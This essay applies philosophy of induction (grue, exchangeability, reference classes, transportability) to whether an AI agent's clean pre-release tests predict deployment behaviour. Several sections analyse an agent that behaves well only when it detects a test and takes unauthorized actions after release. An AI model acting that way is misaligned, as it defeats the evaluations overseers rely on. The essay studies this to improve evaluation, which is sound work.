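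Neth objects that it is unclear how naturalness constrains anyone's probabilities. Relying on naturalness also has a drawback for the company, which has to project the frequency of unauthorized actions. Whether an action is unauthorized depends on what a customer and a company have permitted, so these actions may have very little in common physically.

Sober approaches the riddle through Bayes's theorem. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green. Each hypothesis therefore gives this evidence a probability of 1, so the evidence raises the probability of both by the same factor. However many green emeralds we examine, all-green ends up more probable than all-grue only if it was more probable beforehand. Sober thinks this difference needs more justification than a bare feeling of plausibility. A belief about how emeralds get their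 colors can justify it, such as the belief that they share a microstructure that determines color. But that belief already covers emeralds nobody has examined, so the examined ones cannot establish it on their own.

He also shows that evidence can support a generalization without supporting the next prediction. Suppose someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls taken at random from a source that is half red and half green. You draw 250 of them and all are green. This makes it more probable that the whole urn is green, because 250 opportunities for a red ball have gone. But the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, because the balls got their colors independently. (This is exact only if you leave the drawn balls out. Sober has you put each one back, and then the chance of green rises to about 60%, because you may draw a ball you have already seen.)

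In the same way, 3,000 clean tests automatically raise the probability that all 1,003,000 episodes are clean. They make the next episode more likely to be clean only if there is a positive covariance:

P(clean tests and clean next episode) > P(clean tests) × P(clean next episode).

A common cause, such as the model and permission system that all the episodes share, could produce this covariance, but whether it does so depends on the agent.

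A weakness of Sober's reply is that a defender of grue can make an assumption of the same form, for example that emeralds share a structure that makes them grue, and past observations do not refute her. This would not trouble Sober, because he thinks it is a mistake to ask for a reason that rests only on past experience and logic. He compares it to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond.

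On Frank Jackson and Peter Godfrey-Smith's account, we can project green because observing an emerald makes no difference to whether it is green. As Warren (2021) explains in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, an emerald that we have observed to be green would still have been green if we hadn't observed it. It would not have been grue, because an unobserved emerald has to be blue to be grue. A defender of grue can claim the opposite, that the emerald would still have been grue and therefore would not have been green. Warren distinguishes two ways of understanding this challenge and argues that both fail.

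Hardly anyone takes the opposite claim seriously about gems, but it is a reasonable worry about an agent, because the engineer may not know whether the agent would have stayed clean in a particular episode if the episode had not been a test.

### Whether anyone can fault a grue-friendly prior

In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth (2026) shows how two people can start from similar-looking principles and make opposite predictions from the same observation. Suppose they are about to observe two emeralds, each green or blue. Here, an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. Anna considers zero, one and two green emeralds equally probable, and splits the probability of one green emerald equally between the two possible orders. Ben does the same with the number of grue emeralds. A third person, Clara, gives every sequence the same probability.

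| | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (equal weight on each number of green emeralds) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ben (equal weight on each number of grue emeralds) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Clara (equal weight on each sequence) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three initially think the second emerald has an even chance of being green. After seeing that the first is green, Anna becomes more confident that the second will be too, Ben becomes less confident, and Clara's confidence stays the same, all without breaking the rules of probability.

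Ben's beliefs are exchangeable for color with two emeralds but not with three. His method gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 and blue-blue-green a probability of 1/12, although each sequence has one green emerald. An emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes later and is blue. If we criticize Ben for treating the two sequences differently, he can answer that his beliefs are exchangeable for grue and Anna's are not. Skyrms thought there was no objective way to choose between the two kinds of exchangeability, which express different judgments about how to learn. John Earman also doubted that anyone could rationally criticize such priors.

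Suppes quotes Skyrms's conclusion that projectibility "is a reflection of probabilistic symmetries". He welcomes these symmetries where people can find them or impose them by experiment, but thinks they are rare elsewhere. Geologists and meteorologists mostly have to work without them, as do animals hunting for food. He adds that exchangeable beliefs adapt badly to change because they give old observations as much weight as recent ones.

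Suppes prefers to judge methods of learning by their record of predictions, with recent results counting for more. In his scheme, a method starts with a score of 0.5. After each prediction, we multiply the score by 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and add θ if the prediction was correct. With θ at 0.1, a nearly perfect score falls to about 0.9 after one mistake and about 0.81 after two. The score would help the company notice after release that its predictions were going wrong, but calculating it requires deployment outcomes, which the company does not have when it decides whether to release.

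### Neth's argument from random sampling

Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, looks for the objective reason that Skyrms thought was missing. He suggests that the riddle feels like a paradox because it seems to arise even in the best case for induction. If a shady broker chose the emeralds and also sold bets on the color of the next one, nobody would find it paradoxical that the emeralds already seen were a poor guide. The same goes for a mine where the green emeralds are lighter and lie nearer the surface.

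Neth's best case makes two assumptions. The first is random sampling, under which every order in which we might observe the emeralds is equally probable. The second is that green is *observation-independent*, which means that learning which emeralds are green gives us no information about when we observe them. Neth treats both as conditions on a person's beliefs before she sees any emeralds.

He proves that someone who meets both conditions has exchangeable beliefs about color. Suppose that there are *n* emeralds, that we will observe all of them, and that a particular *k* of them are green. A color sequence with *k* greens, such as green-blue-green, comes about whenever the green emeralds fall in the green places and the blue ones in the blue places. We can arrange the green emeralds among their places in *k*! ways and the blue ones among theirs in (*n* − *k*)! ways. So *k*!(*n* − *k*)!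 of the *n*! possible orders produce the sequence. Random sampling makes all these orders equally probable, and observation-independence means that they stay equally probable once we know which emeralds are green. The probability of the sequence is therefore

k!(n − k)! / n! = 1 / C(n, k).

This probability depends only on how many emeralds are green, so any two sequences with the same number of greens are equally probable. The same is true whichever *k* emeralds are green, so it remains true when we average over our uncertainty about which ones are. The beliefs are therefore exchangeable, as de Finetti's theorem requires. Neth derives this from the two assumptions instead of treating it as a personal judgment.

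The result limits the prior probability of all-grue, the hypothesis that the first *k* of *n* emeralds we observe are green and the rest are blue. That is one of the C(n, k) ways to order *k* green emeralds and *n* − *k* blue ones, so its prior probability is at most 1/C(n, k). The limit is 1/252 if the first 5 of 10 emeralds are green, 1/15,504 if the first 5 of 20 are, and 1/2,118,760 if the first 5 of 50 are. A person's prior reaches the limit only if she is certain that exactly *k* emeralds are green. All-green has no such limit, because there is only one way to order *n* green emeralds.

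Suppose we are about to observe four emeralds and think every number of greens from zero to four is equally probable. The hypothesis that all four are green then has a prior probability of 1/5. The hypothesis that the first two are green and the last two blue has a prior of only 1/30, because the 1/5 probability of exactly two greens is divided equally among six arrangements. If the first two emeralds turn out to be green, the probabilities rise to 60% and 10%. The evidence has not changed the ratio of six to one, as we would expect from Sober's argument.

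Someone whose probabilities are exchangeable should find all-grue more probable than all-green if she thinks that exactly 5 of 10 emeralds being green is more than 252 times as probable as all 10 being green. She may have strong reasons to think so.

### Why the same argument fails for grue

Neth argues that random sampling gives us no reason to assume exchangeability for grue and bleen. This answers the objection, suggested by Goodman's symmetry, that we could assume it and the same counting would then limit the probability of all-green.

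He works through a case with two emeralds, *a* and *b*, which we observe in random order. An emerald is again grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue, and bleen otherwise. You think there is a 0.6 chance that both are blue and a 0.4 chance that both are green. You will observe a grue emerald and then a bleen one if both are green, and a bleen one and then a grue one if both are blue. Exchangeability for grue would require these two sequences to be equally probable, so you would have to think that the emeralds are as likely to be green as blue. But random sampling gives you no information about which color is more common, and you are free to think that the emeralds are probably blue.

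With the same numbers, grue is not observation-independent. Emerald *a* is grue if it is green and comes first (probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) or blue and comes second (probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Learning that *a* is grue therefore raises the probability that it comes second from 0.5 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Learning that *a* is green leaves that probability at 0.5.

This difference does not depend on vocabulary. A person who learned "grue" as a child and defines "green" in terms of it will get the same 0.6 and 0.5 if she has the same beliefs about the emeralds. To resist the conclusion, she would have to believe that color is evidence about the order of observation even under random sampling. Neth says this is almost like believing in magic.

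Checking observation-independence one emerald at a time is not enough. Suppose we know that two of four emeralds are green and two are blue, but not which are which. An emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes later and is blue. Learning whether any one emerald is grue gives us no information about its position. But if we learn that exactly one of the four is grue, we know that it doesn't come first. (Neth gives a similar example in which we know which two are green, but there a single emerald's grueness does reveal something about its position.) Similarly, the company could find that each episode, considered alone, has the same chance of failing and still be wrong to treat the whole sequence as exchangeable.

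### What Neth leaves open

Neth does not claim to have refuted every skeptic. A skeptic can reject random sampling, although she then gives up the claim that the riddle arises in the best case for induction. She can also insist that grue is observation-independent and green is not. This position is consistent, though Neth thinks it implausible. He says little about what grounds our belief that some properties are observation-independent, and allows that looking for objective grounds may be a mistake. His argument also leaves open the wider problem that different theories can fit the same evidence.

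The blog post *a brief response to dr eugene earnshaw* (2017) raises a problem for the assumption of random sampling. It objects that a sample is not random if it comes entirely from one period, and that we can define a predicate like "grue" for any such period. This objection applies to the company's tests, which all come before release. Neth could reply that his assumption concerns beliefs about order, and that we can hold it without having drawn emeralds from the future.

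Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, defends a similar understanding of randomness, which he takes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. On this view, a case is random for us if we know nothing suggesting that it is more or less likely than other cases of its kind to have the property. Roberts gives the example of a cat that walks up to him. He infers that it probably likes having its ears scratched, because most cats do, although no random procedure selected it. The inference would fail if he knew he was in a neighborhood full of disturbed cats. The company's situation is closer to the second case, because it knows that its own staff wrote the test cases and that none of them contained a hostile e-mail.

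### Clean in tests only

Neth writes about emeralds and does not discuss AI systems, so applying his argument to the company's agent goes beyond it. An episode is "grue-clean" if it is a test and is clean, or if it is not a test and contains an unauthorized action. All 3,000 test episodes are both clean and grue-clean. If we project "clean", we expect a million clean episodes after release, but if we project "grue-clean", we expect a million episodes with unauthorized actions. The test record fits an agent that always behaves well and an agent that behaves well only when tested equally.

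Suppose that the company had all 1,003,000 cases in advance and chose 3,000 of them at random as tests, and that the agent would do the same thing in any given case whether or not it was a test. Then Neth's two assumptions are reasonable, and the limit applies. The hypothesis that the 3,000 tested cases are clean and all the others fail describes only one of the C(1,003,000, 3,000) ways to place the failures, so its prior probability is at most 1 divided by a number with more than 8,800 digits.

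A more realistic worry is an agent that fails occasionally in deployment but happened not to fail in the tests. If 10,000 of the cases would produce a failure, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen tests would miss them all is about 1 in 12 trillion. If only 100 would, the chance is 74%. Random tests are therefore very unlikely to miss a large number of failures entirely, but they give much less protection against a small number.

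These figures depend on the assumption that testing a case does not change what the agent does in it. Being a test can be linked to a good outcome in two ways. One is selection, where the testers pick cases that the agent handles well, as miners find the green emeralds first if those lie nearer the surface. The other is an effect of testing, where the agent acts differently because it is being tested, so that what Thorn and Schurz call domain stability fails. Choosing cases at random removes selection, because the agent's likely performance no longer influences which cases become tests. It does not remove an effect of testing, because that occurs after the company has chosen the cases.

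Suppose that the company chooses its cases at random and that the security engineer has three hypotheses about the agent:

- The agent never takes an unauthorized action (50%).
- It takes one in 1% of episodes, whether or not they are tests (40%).
- It never takes one in a test and takes one in 1% of deployment episodes (10%).

An agent that failed in 1% of all episodes would have about a 1 in 12 trillion chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a clean record practically eliminates that hypothesis. Under the other two hypotheses, a clean record was certain, so the ratio of their probabilities is still five to one. The engineer should now be 83% confident that the agent never takes an unauthorized action and 17% confident that it takes them only in deployment. The clean tests have made her more worried than before that the agent behaves well only in tests. Another 27,000 clean tests would leave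 both figures unchanged.

Her beliefs were not exchangeable to begin with, because she expected a higher failure rate in deployment than in the tests. Neth's limit therefore does not apply to her, even though the company chose the cases at random.

Software can easily behave differently when it is observed, whereas it seems absurd that observing an emerald should affect its color. A program can check the date or the name of the server it is running on, and an AI model may respond to some feature of the test that its developers never noticed. Until the company has evidence on whether its agent can tell that it is being tested, a claim that the agent's good behavior is observation-independent rests on a guess about how the agent works.

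The company can project its test results more safely if it chooses the property carefully. "No reviewer reported an unauthorized action" is a bad choice if reviewers read every test log but few logs after release, because reports will become rarer even if the agent's behavior stays the same. "The agent does not attempt an unauthorized action" avoids that problem, but it depends on the model's decisions, which might change if the model picks up signs of a test. "The permission system blocks every unauthorized action that the agent attempts" may be easier to project. If the system checks each action against a fixed list and receives no information about whether the episode is a test, an engineer can confirm from its code that it treats the same action the same way in tests and after release. But if the agent attempts no unauthorized actions in the tests, they won't show whether the list is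 complete, so the testers would have to submit forbidden actions themselves.

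## Choosing the class of cases

Once the company has chosen a property it can score the same way before and after release, it still has to decide which tests bear on a given customer. Suppose a lawyer in Germany asks the agent to send a draft contract to a client. The request is an e-mail task, a German-language task and a law-firm task, and the agent may have failed at a different rate in tests of each kind. A *reference class* is the set of cases whose frequency we use as the probability for a single case. The reference-class problem is that a single case belongs to many such sets.

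### Venn, Reichenbach and the narrowest class

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both figures could be true, and neither shows whether an Englishman with consumption should go.

Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as the limit of a frequency, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. This is often good advice. If the company knows the failure rate for e-mail tasks, it should predict the lawyer's case from that rate rather than the rate for all tasks.

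The rule does not help with Venn's traveler, because neither of his classes contains the other. The company may be in the same position. Suppose it has run 400 German-language episodes with 2 failures (0.5%) and 300 law-firm episodes with 12 (4%). Only 6 episodes belonged to both classes, and none failed. The two rates do not determine the rate for German law firms, and 6 episodes without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate up to 39%. Reichenbach recognized this difficulty and advised collecting more cases in the common class. The company can do that for German law firms, but not for every combination of classes that customers will bring.

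Reichenbach's rule also leaves the choice open because it sets no minimum number of observations for statistics to count as "reliable." A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer observations. The narrowest class contains only the lawyer's request, so it has no statistics until the request has been handled.

Another proposal is to look for a class in which every part has the same rate as the whole. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) objects that this requirement covers all possible ways of dividing the data, so nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation.

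### Whether other views of probability escape

Philosophers usually treat the problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that it affects versions of every major interpretation. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly some evidence supports a statement, so it depends on which evidence we include. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a setup to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features we count as part of the setup. Subjectivists who want degrees of belief to follow known frequencies have to specify which frequencies.

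Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem. De Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, which she can do without choosing a reference class. Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories because they do not make clear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. The product manager who is 99.9% sure of a clean episode and the engineer who is 98% sure both meet de Finetti's requirement.

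Hájek split the problem in two. The first question is what the probability of the lawyer's case really is. He thought this question disappears if we take conditional probability as basic, because the case then has one probability given that it is in German and another given that it comes from a law firm, and there is no further probability that is the real one. The second question, which the company faces, is which of these probabilities to act on. Hájek conceded that this one remains.

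*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that we cannot solve the reference class problem by interpreting probabilities as credences (degrees of belief) instead of propensities. It argues that the difficulty is deciding which objective considerations ought to constrain our credences.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a more hopeful reply for people who make many predictions at once. It argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for them, although the tools cannot solve it for one individual. Suppose the manager gives every law-firm episode a 0.5% chance of failing and the engineer gives it 4%. One episode will hardly show who is closer, but over 1,000 such episodes he expects 5 failures and she expects 40, so the count will be strong evidence against at least one of them. They still won't know the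 probability for the lawyer's request, but the company is deciding about a million episodes, and accurate probabilities for groups of episodes help greatly with that decision. Checking those probabilities requires outcomes from the groups, which before release can only come from tests.

### Which cases resemble the next one

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, the statisticians Lindley and Novick (1981) treated inference as a step from observed units, such as patients, to a further unit. They complained that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore this connection. They called a further unit exchangeable with the observed ones in some quantity, such as recovery, if all the units together are exchangeable in that quantity. Units that are exchangeable in one quantity may not be exchangeable in another.

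Their main example has 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated patients did better overall, but treated men did worse than untreated men and treated women did worse than untreated women. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the overall rates average over different mixes of men and women. Three-quarters of the treated patients were men, who recover more often with or without the treatment, and three-quarters of the untreated patients were women.

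The reversal can occur only if the dividing feature is related to both the treatment and the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early Covid-19 data, in which the overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate within every age group was higher in China.

Lindley and Novick then asked what to do for a new patient whose sex we don't know. They judged the patient exchangeable in recovery with past patients of the same sex and treatment, and gave each sex a weight of one half because the decision to treat would not depend on sex. This gives a recovery rate of 40% with treatment and 50% without, so the patient is better off without it. The observed 50% recovery rate among treated patients reflects how a doctor happened to allocate the treatment, perhaps because he distrusted it and was reluctant to give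 it to women.

Lindley and Novick then applied the same numbers to a different example. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. A plant's variety affects its height, so a new plant is exchangeable with past plants of its variety in height and yield together. We should therefore use the overall rates and plant the white variety, even though it does worse among both tall and short plants. Because the right analysis differs between the two examples, Lindley and Novick concluded that no single method of analyzing the numbers could be right.

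The company faces both situations. Suppose two versions of the agent receive the same 10,000 requests. The old version opens the customer's mailbox in 8,000 of them and fails in 1% of those and 0.1% of the others, for 82 failures in total. The new version opens the mailbox only in the 1,000 requests that need it and fails in 2% of those and 0.2% of the others, for 38 failures in total. Its failure rate is twice as high in each class, but customers who send these requests will see fewer than half as many failures. Opening the mailbox is like the height of the plant, because the version influences it. The language of the request is like the patient's sex, because the customer chooses it before the agent acts.

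Lindley and Novick avoided expressing this distinction in terms of causes because they thought nobody had defined the concept well. But we would struggle to judge which plants are exchangeable without knowing that variety affects height. Stating the judgment in terms of exchangeability makes it precise but doesn't supply the knowledge behind it.

They also connected exchangeability with the statistician R. A. Fisher's idea of a population. Fisher required that we be unable to identify any part of the population with a different frequency, although he thought such parts must exist. His condition is weaker than requiring that no such part exist and, like Kyburg's idea of randomness, it depends on what the person judging knows.

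Even with the right class of cases, an evaluator can use the wrong conditional probability. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the episodes in which the agent fails and 1% of the others. If 5% of test episodes are failures, about 81% of the flags in the test are correct. If only 0.1% of deployment episodes are failures and the monitor's two rates stay the same, about 7% of the flags there will be correct. The 80% carries over to deployment, but the 81% does not because it depends on how common failures are. Lindley and Novick make the same point about a diagnostic test used in a city where the disease may be more common.

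### Partial exchangeability

De Finetti developed an intermediate position between treating all episodes alike and treating each kind of episode as unrelated to the others. Outcomes are *partially exchangeable* if they are exchangeable within each of several kinds of case but not across the kinds. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger 2016) gives the examples of flips of two different coins and medical trials with men and women.

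De Finetti proved a representation theorem for this case too. Suppose the record consists of *m* chat episodes with *j* failures and *n* tool episodes with *k* failures. If a person's beliefs are partially exchangeable however long both sequences grow, the probability she gives to any particular record has the form

∫∫ p^j (1 − p)^(m−j) q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dμ(p, q),

where *p* is the chat failure rate, *q* is the tool failure rate and μ is now a distribution over pairs of rates. Everything she believes about how the two kinds are related is in μ. If she puts all its weight on pairs with *p* = *q*, she is back to ordinary exchangeability and should pool the data. If her opinions about *p* and *q* are independent, chat episodes give her no information about tool episodes.

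Most people would be somewhere in between, and de Finetti regarded this as a form of reasoning by analogy. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the agent's training worked. If it worked, the agent fails in 0.1% of chats and 1% of tool episodes. If not, the agent fails in 0.2% of chats and 10% of tool episodes. Before testing, she expects 5.5% of tool episodes to fail. After 1,000 clean chats, she is 73% confident that the training worked, and her expected failure rate for tools falls to 3.4%, although she has not seen the agent use a tool.

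The influence of chats fades once she has direct evidence. If she sees one failure in 100 tool episodes, her expected tool failure rate is 1.0%, the same as it would have been without the chats. As Huttegger explains, this is because the trials are independent given the two rates, even though the rates may depend on each other in the prior. The company can use chat results to form an early opinion about tools, but that opinion is only as good as the assumed link between the two rates, which the company cannot check with chat results.

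### Reweighting a test to match deployment

Suppose the company tests a new agent for one kind of failure, passing a customer's data to someone who should not have it. Some customers only chat with the agent, and others connect it to their files and e-mail. The company runs 10,000 test episodes.

| | Episodes | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Tools | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
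| Pooled | 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% |

If the company pools the results, it will expect 5,900 failures in a million episodes. This is right only if a tenth of deployment episodes use tools, as in the tests. If half do, the company should weight the two rates equally:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

That is 25,500 failures per million episodes, more than four times the pooled figure. In general, the reweighted estimate is the average of the test failure rates for each kind of case, weighted by each kind's share of deployment.

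The calculation needs a forecast of how often customers' episodes will use tools. Each additional ten percentage points of tool use adds about half a point to the failure rate, so if only 30% of episodes use tools, the estimate is 1.57%. The company also has to regard test and deployment episodes as exchangeable within each kind. If its testers gave the agent simpler files than customers have, the 5% failure rate for episodes with tool use will not apply to deployment. Whether a split into kinds is fine enough depends on which features of the cases affect the outcome.

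Reweighting also shows how uncertain the company's estimate is. The standard error, a measure of likely sampling error, is 0.08 percentage points for the pooled rate but 0.34 for the reweighted rate, because half the weight in the reweighted rate falls on only 1,000 episodes. An approximate 95% range for the reweighted rate is 1.9% to 3.2%. If the company had divided the 10,000 tests equally between chat and tools, the standard error of the reweighted rate would have been about 0.16.

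Simpson's paradox can also mislead the company. Suppose a second agent fails in 1 of 2,000 chats (0.05%) and 320 of 8,000 tool episodes (4%). Its pooled rate is 3.21%, more than five times the first agent's 0.59%, although it does better on both kinds of task. It would fail in 2.025% of episodes in a deployment that is half chat and half tools, compared with 2.55% for the first agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis implies that the ranking cannot reverse in this way if the company gives both agents the same mix of tests.

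### The cost of a narrow class

Since splitting the tests into chat and tools improved the estimate so much, the company might go on splitting. The table shows the 1,000 tool episodes divided evenly by the four tools, then also by five languages, and then also by ten industries, with an assumed true failure rate of 5% in every class.

| Division | Classes | Episodes in each | Chance that a class has no failures | 95% upper limit for a class with no failures |
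|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.3% |
| Tool | 4 | 250 | 1 in 370,000 | 1.2% |
| Tool and language | 20 | 50 | 8% | 5.8% |
| Tool, language and industry | 200 | 5 | 77% | 45% |

With 200 classes, about 155 would show a failure rate of 0%, about 41 would show 20% and 4 or 5 would show 40% or more. An analyst could easily mistake a high rate for Spanish-speaking insurers for a real difference, though the agent treats all customers alike. The classes with no failures would be just as misleading, because five episodes without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. Under Reichenbach's rule, the company would stop somewhere above the bottom row, but the classes it gave up might be the ones that really differ.

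Statisticians usually respond with a hierarchical model, which treats the rates of the classes as draws from a common distribution and moves each class's estimate toward the overall average. According to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), how far the estimates move in the simplest such model depends on how much the underlying effects vary relative to the uncertainty in estimating them.

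Suppose the company's prior for each class is equivalent to having seen one failure in 20 earlier episodes, which allows for wide differences between classes. A class with one failure in five episodes then gets an estimate of 2/25, or 8%, instead of 20%, and a class with no failures in five gets 4% instead of 0%. If the prior is equivalent to 10 failures in 200 episodes, meaning the company expects the classes to be much alike, the estimates are 5.4% and 4.9%. Under either prior, the estimate for a class with many tested episodes would be close to its own failure frequency.

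These models assume that the classes themselves are exchangeable. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether this was realistic for schools, since the records show that schools differ widely. The assumption allows for wide differences, because a person can expect schools to differ a great deal and still have no idea which will be better. But if the records show which schools do better, she has to use that information. Similarly, a company that knows that law firms send more confidential files should not model them as one more industry drawn from the same distribution.

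### What to count as one case

Test reports often give failures "per 1,000" without making clear whether the unit is a response, a conversation or a user. The choice of unit changes both the rate and the number of independent observations behind it.

Suppose an agent fails in one response in 1,000 and each conversation has 20 responses. If failures are independent, about 2% of conversations will contain one. If a conversation that goes wrong does so in every response, only 0.1% of conversations will contain a failure. The rate per user also depends on how failures are grouped. Suppose 0.1% of conversations fail and each user has 50 conversations a month. If failures are independent, 4.9% of users will see at least one in a month. If all the failures fall on 1% of users, whose work makes the agent fail in 10% of their conversations, only about 1% of users will see a failure, but nearly all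 of them will see several. A company that promises something to each customer should calculate the rate per customer.

Repeated runs of the same prompt are an especially common trap. AI models usually generate text with some randomness, so testers run a prompt several times. The runs may be exchangeable with one another, but they are not exchangeable with runs of a new prompt, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. The prompts act like the different coins in partial exchangeability. If there are *N* runs in total, *r* for each prompt, the number of independent cases they are worth for estimating the average rate is about

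N / (1 + (r − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of one prompt. It is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a prompt end the same way.

Suppose the company's 1,000 tool episodes were 100 prompts with 10 runs each. If the 50 failures came from 5 prompts that failed every time, ρ is 1, the runs give only as much information as 100 separate prompts, and the standard error of the 5% rate is 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7. If 50 prompts failed once each, the runs give about as much information as 1,000 separate prompts.

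A clean test gives no such clue, because runs that all succeed look the same whatever ρ is. If the 3,000 clean episodes from the earlier test were 10 runs of each of 300 prompts, and runs of the same prompt always agreed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts would be 1%, not 0.1%. More runs of the same prompts could help the company find occasional failures on those prompts, but would not show how the agent handles untested requests.

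The model version can also be a unit. A company that tests one version on 100,000 prompts has plenty of evidence about that version but only one case to go on for versions in general. If it has measured the failure rates of five earlier versions and regards the next as exchangeable with them, the chance that the next version is worse than all five is at most 1 in 6. More tests on the earlier versions would make those rates more precise, but the company would still have only five versions to compare with the next one.

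## Deciding which features of the test must persist

When the company reweighted its test results to match deployment, it expected 2.55% of episodes to pass a customer's data to the wrong person. It assumed that tool episodes would fail at the same rate after release as in testing. Suppose the agent fails in 4% of tool episodes with short files and 14% of those with long files. A tenth of the testers' tool episodes had long files, which gives the 5% failure rate they measured. If half of the customers' tool episodes have long files, 9% of them will fail, and the rate for the whole deployment will be 4.55%. The company would then need to reweight by file length as well as tool use.

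### Two conditions for carrying a failure rate over

If the outcome depends on a feature of the test, that feature must persist in deployment, or the company must measure it in both places and adjust for the difference. To state this exactly, let *Y* be the outcome of an episode, *S* a marker for whether the episode is a test or part of the deployment, and *Z* the features that the company takes into account. The first condition is that

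P(Y = 1 | Z = z, S = test) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z, S = deployment)

for every combination of features *z*. *Y* is then independent of *S* given *Z*: once we know an episode's features, learning whether it was a test tells us nothing more about its outcome. Test and deployment episodes that meet this condition are *exchangeable given the features*. In the example, the condition fails if *Z* contains only tool use. It holds if *Z* also contains file length, provided nothing else makes a difference.

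Only some differences between test and deployment belong in *Z*. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they apply a trial's result to patients outside the trial. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) gives their rule, which is to adjust for variables that both change the treatment's effect and are distributed differently in the two groups. If a tenth of customers' tool episodes had involved long files, as in the test, the company could safely have ignored file length.

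The second condition is *overlap*, meaning that every combination of relevant features found in deployment also occurs in the tests. The security engineer's hostile e-mails violate it. Suppose that 1% of customers' episodes will contain one, and none of the 3,000 clean tests did. The million episodes will include 10,000 of a kind the company has never observed. Even if the agent never fails in any other episode, the claim of at most 100 unauthorized actions holds only if it fails in at most 1% of these. Reweighting the test results can't show whether it does, because the company has no failure rate for these episodes to weight.

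Adding features to *Z* often makes the first condition more plausible but the second harder to meet. It brings back the problem of narrow classes, because the tests have to cover every combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls this the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of test cases needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks vary.

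Statisticians can in principle check overlap from a list of features, without any outcomes. The first condition is harder to check because it compares outcomes in testing and deployment, and there are no deployment outcomes before release. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes the medical counterpart of this condition as often a strong and untestable assumption, which people have to judge from their knowledge of the subject.

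Taking part in a trial can also affect the outcome directly, for example through "Hawthorne effects", which are changes that occur because people know they are in a study. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) assumes that there are no such direct effects. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) drops the assumption, but its condition then concerns the outcomes that patients outside the trial would have had if they had taken part. For the company, this would be equivalent to estimating how the agent would behave if every customer's episode were a test, which is not what its customers care about.

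### Using causal knowledge to choose the features

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a result *transportable* if we can infer what it would be in a new population from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. They noticed that most earlier writing listed threats, or reasons a result might not carry over, and seldom stated the assumptions under which it would. In their view, citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A company can likewise list a dozen limitations in its test report without saying what it assumes about customers.

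One of their examples is a trial in Los Angeles whose results we want to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, we can weight the effects by New York's ages. Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill is related to age but doesn't affect the outcome. If New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands. If the skills differ because the ages do, it may not, even though the data on language skill look the same in both cases.

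The same thing can happen to the company. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, and message length itself doesn't affect its failure rate. In the tests, a fifth of the tasks were complex. Long messages were used for 10% of simple tasks and 60% of complex ones, so the agent failed more often on long messages (6.4%) than on short ones (1.9%). After release, the company finds that half of customers' messages are long, compared with 20% in the tests. Customers may be dictating their messages, which makes half of them long whatever the task, or they may be bringing harder tasks.

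| Why messages are longer | Complex tasks in deployment | Actual failure rate | Test rate, unadjusted | Test rate, reweighted by message length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers dictate | 20% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.15% |
| Customers bring harder tasks | 80% | 8.2% | 2.8% | 4.15% |

Reweighting by message length gives the wrong answer in both cases. If customers dictate their messages, the test rate needs no adjustment. If they bring harder tasks, the reweighted rate is only about half the real one. Reweighting by task complexity would have given the right answer both times, but the company would have needed to know that complexity influences the agent and message length does not.

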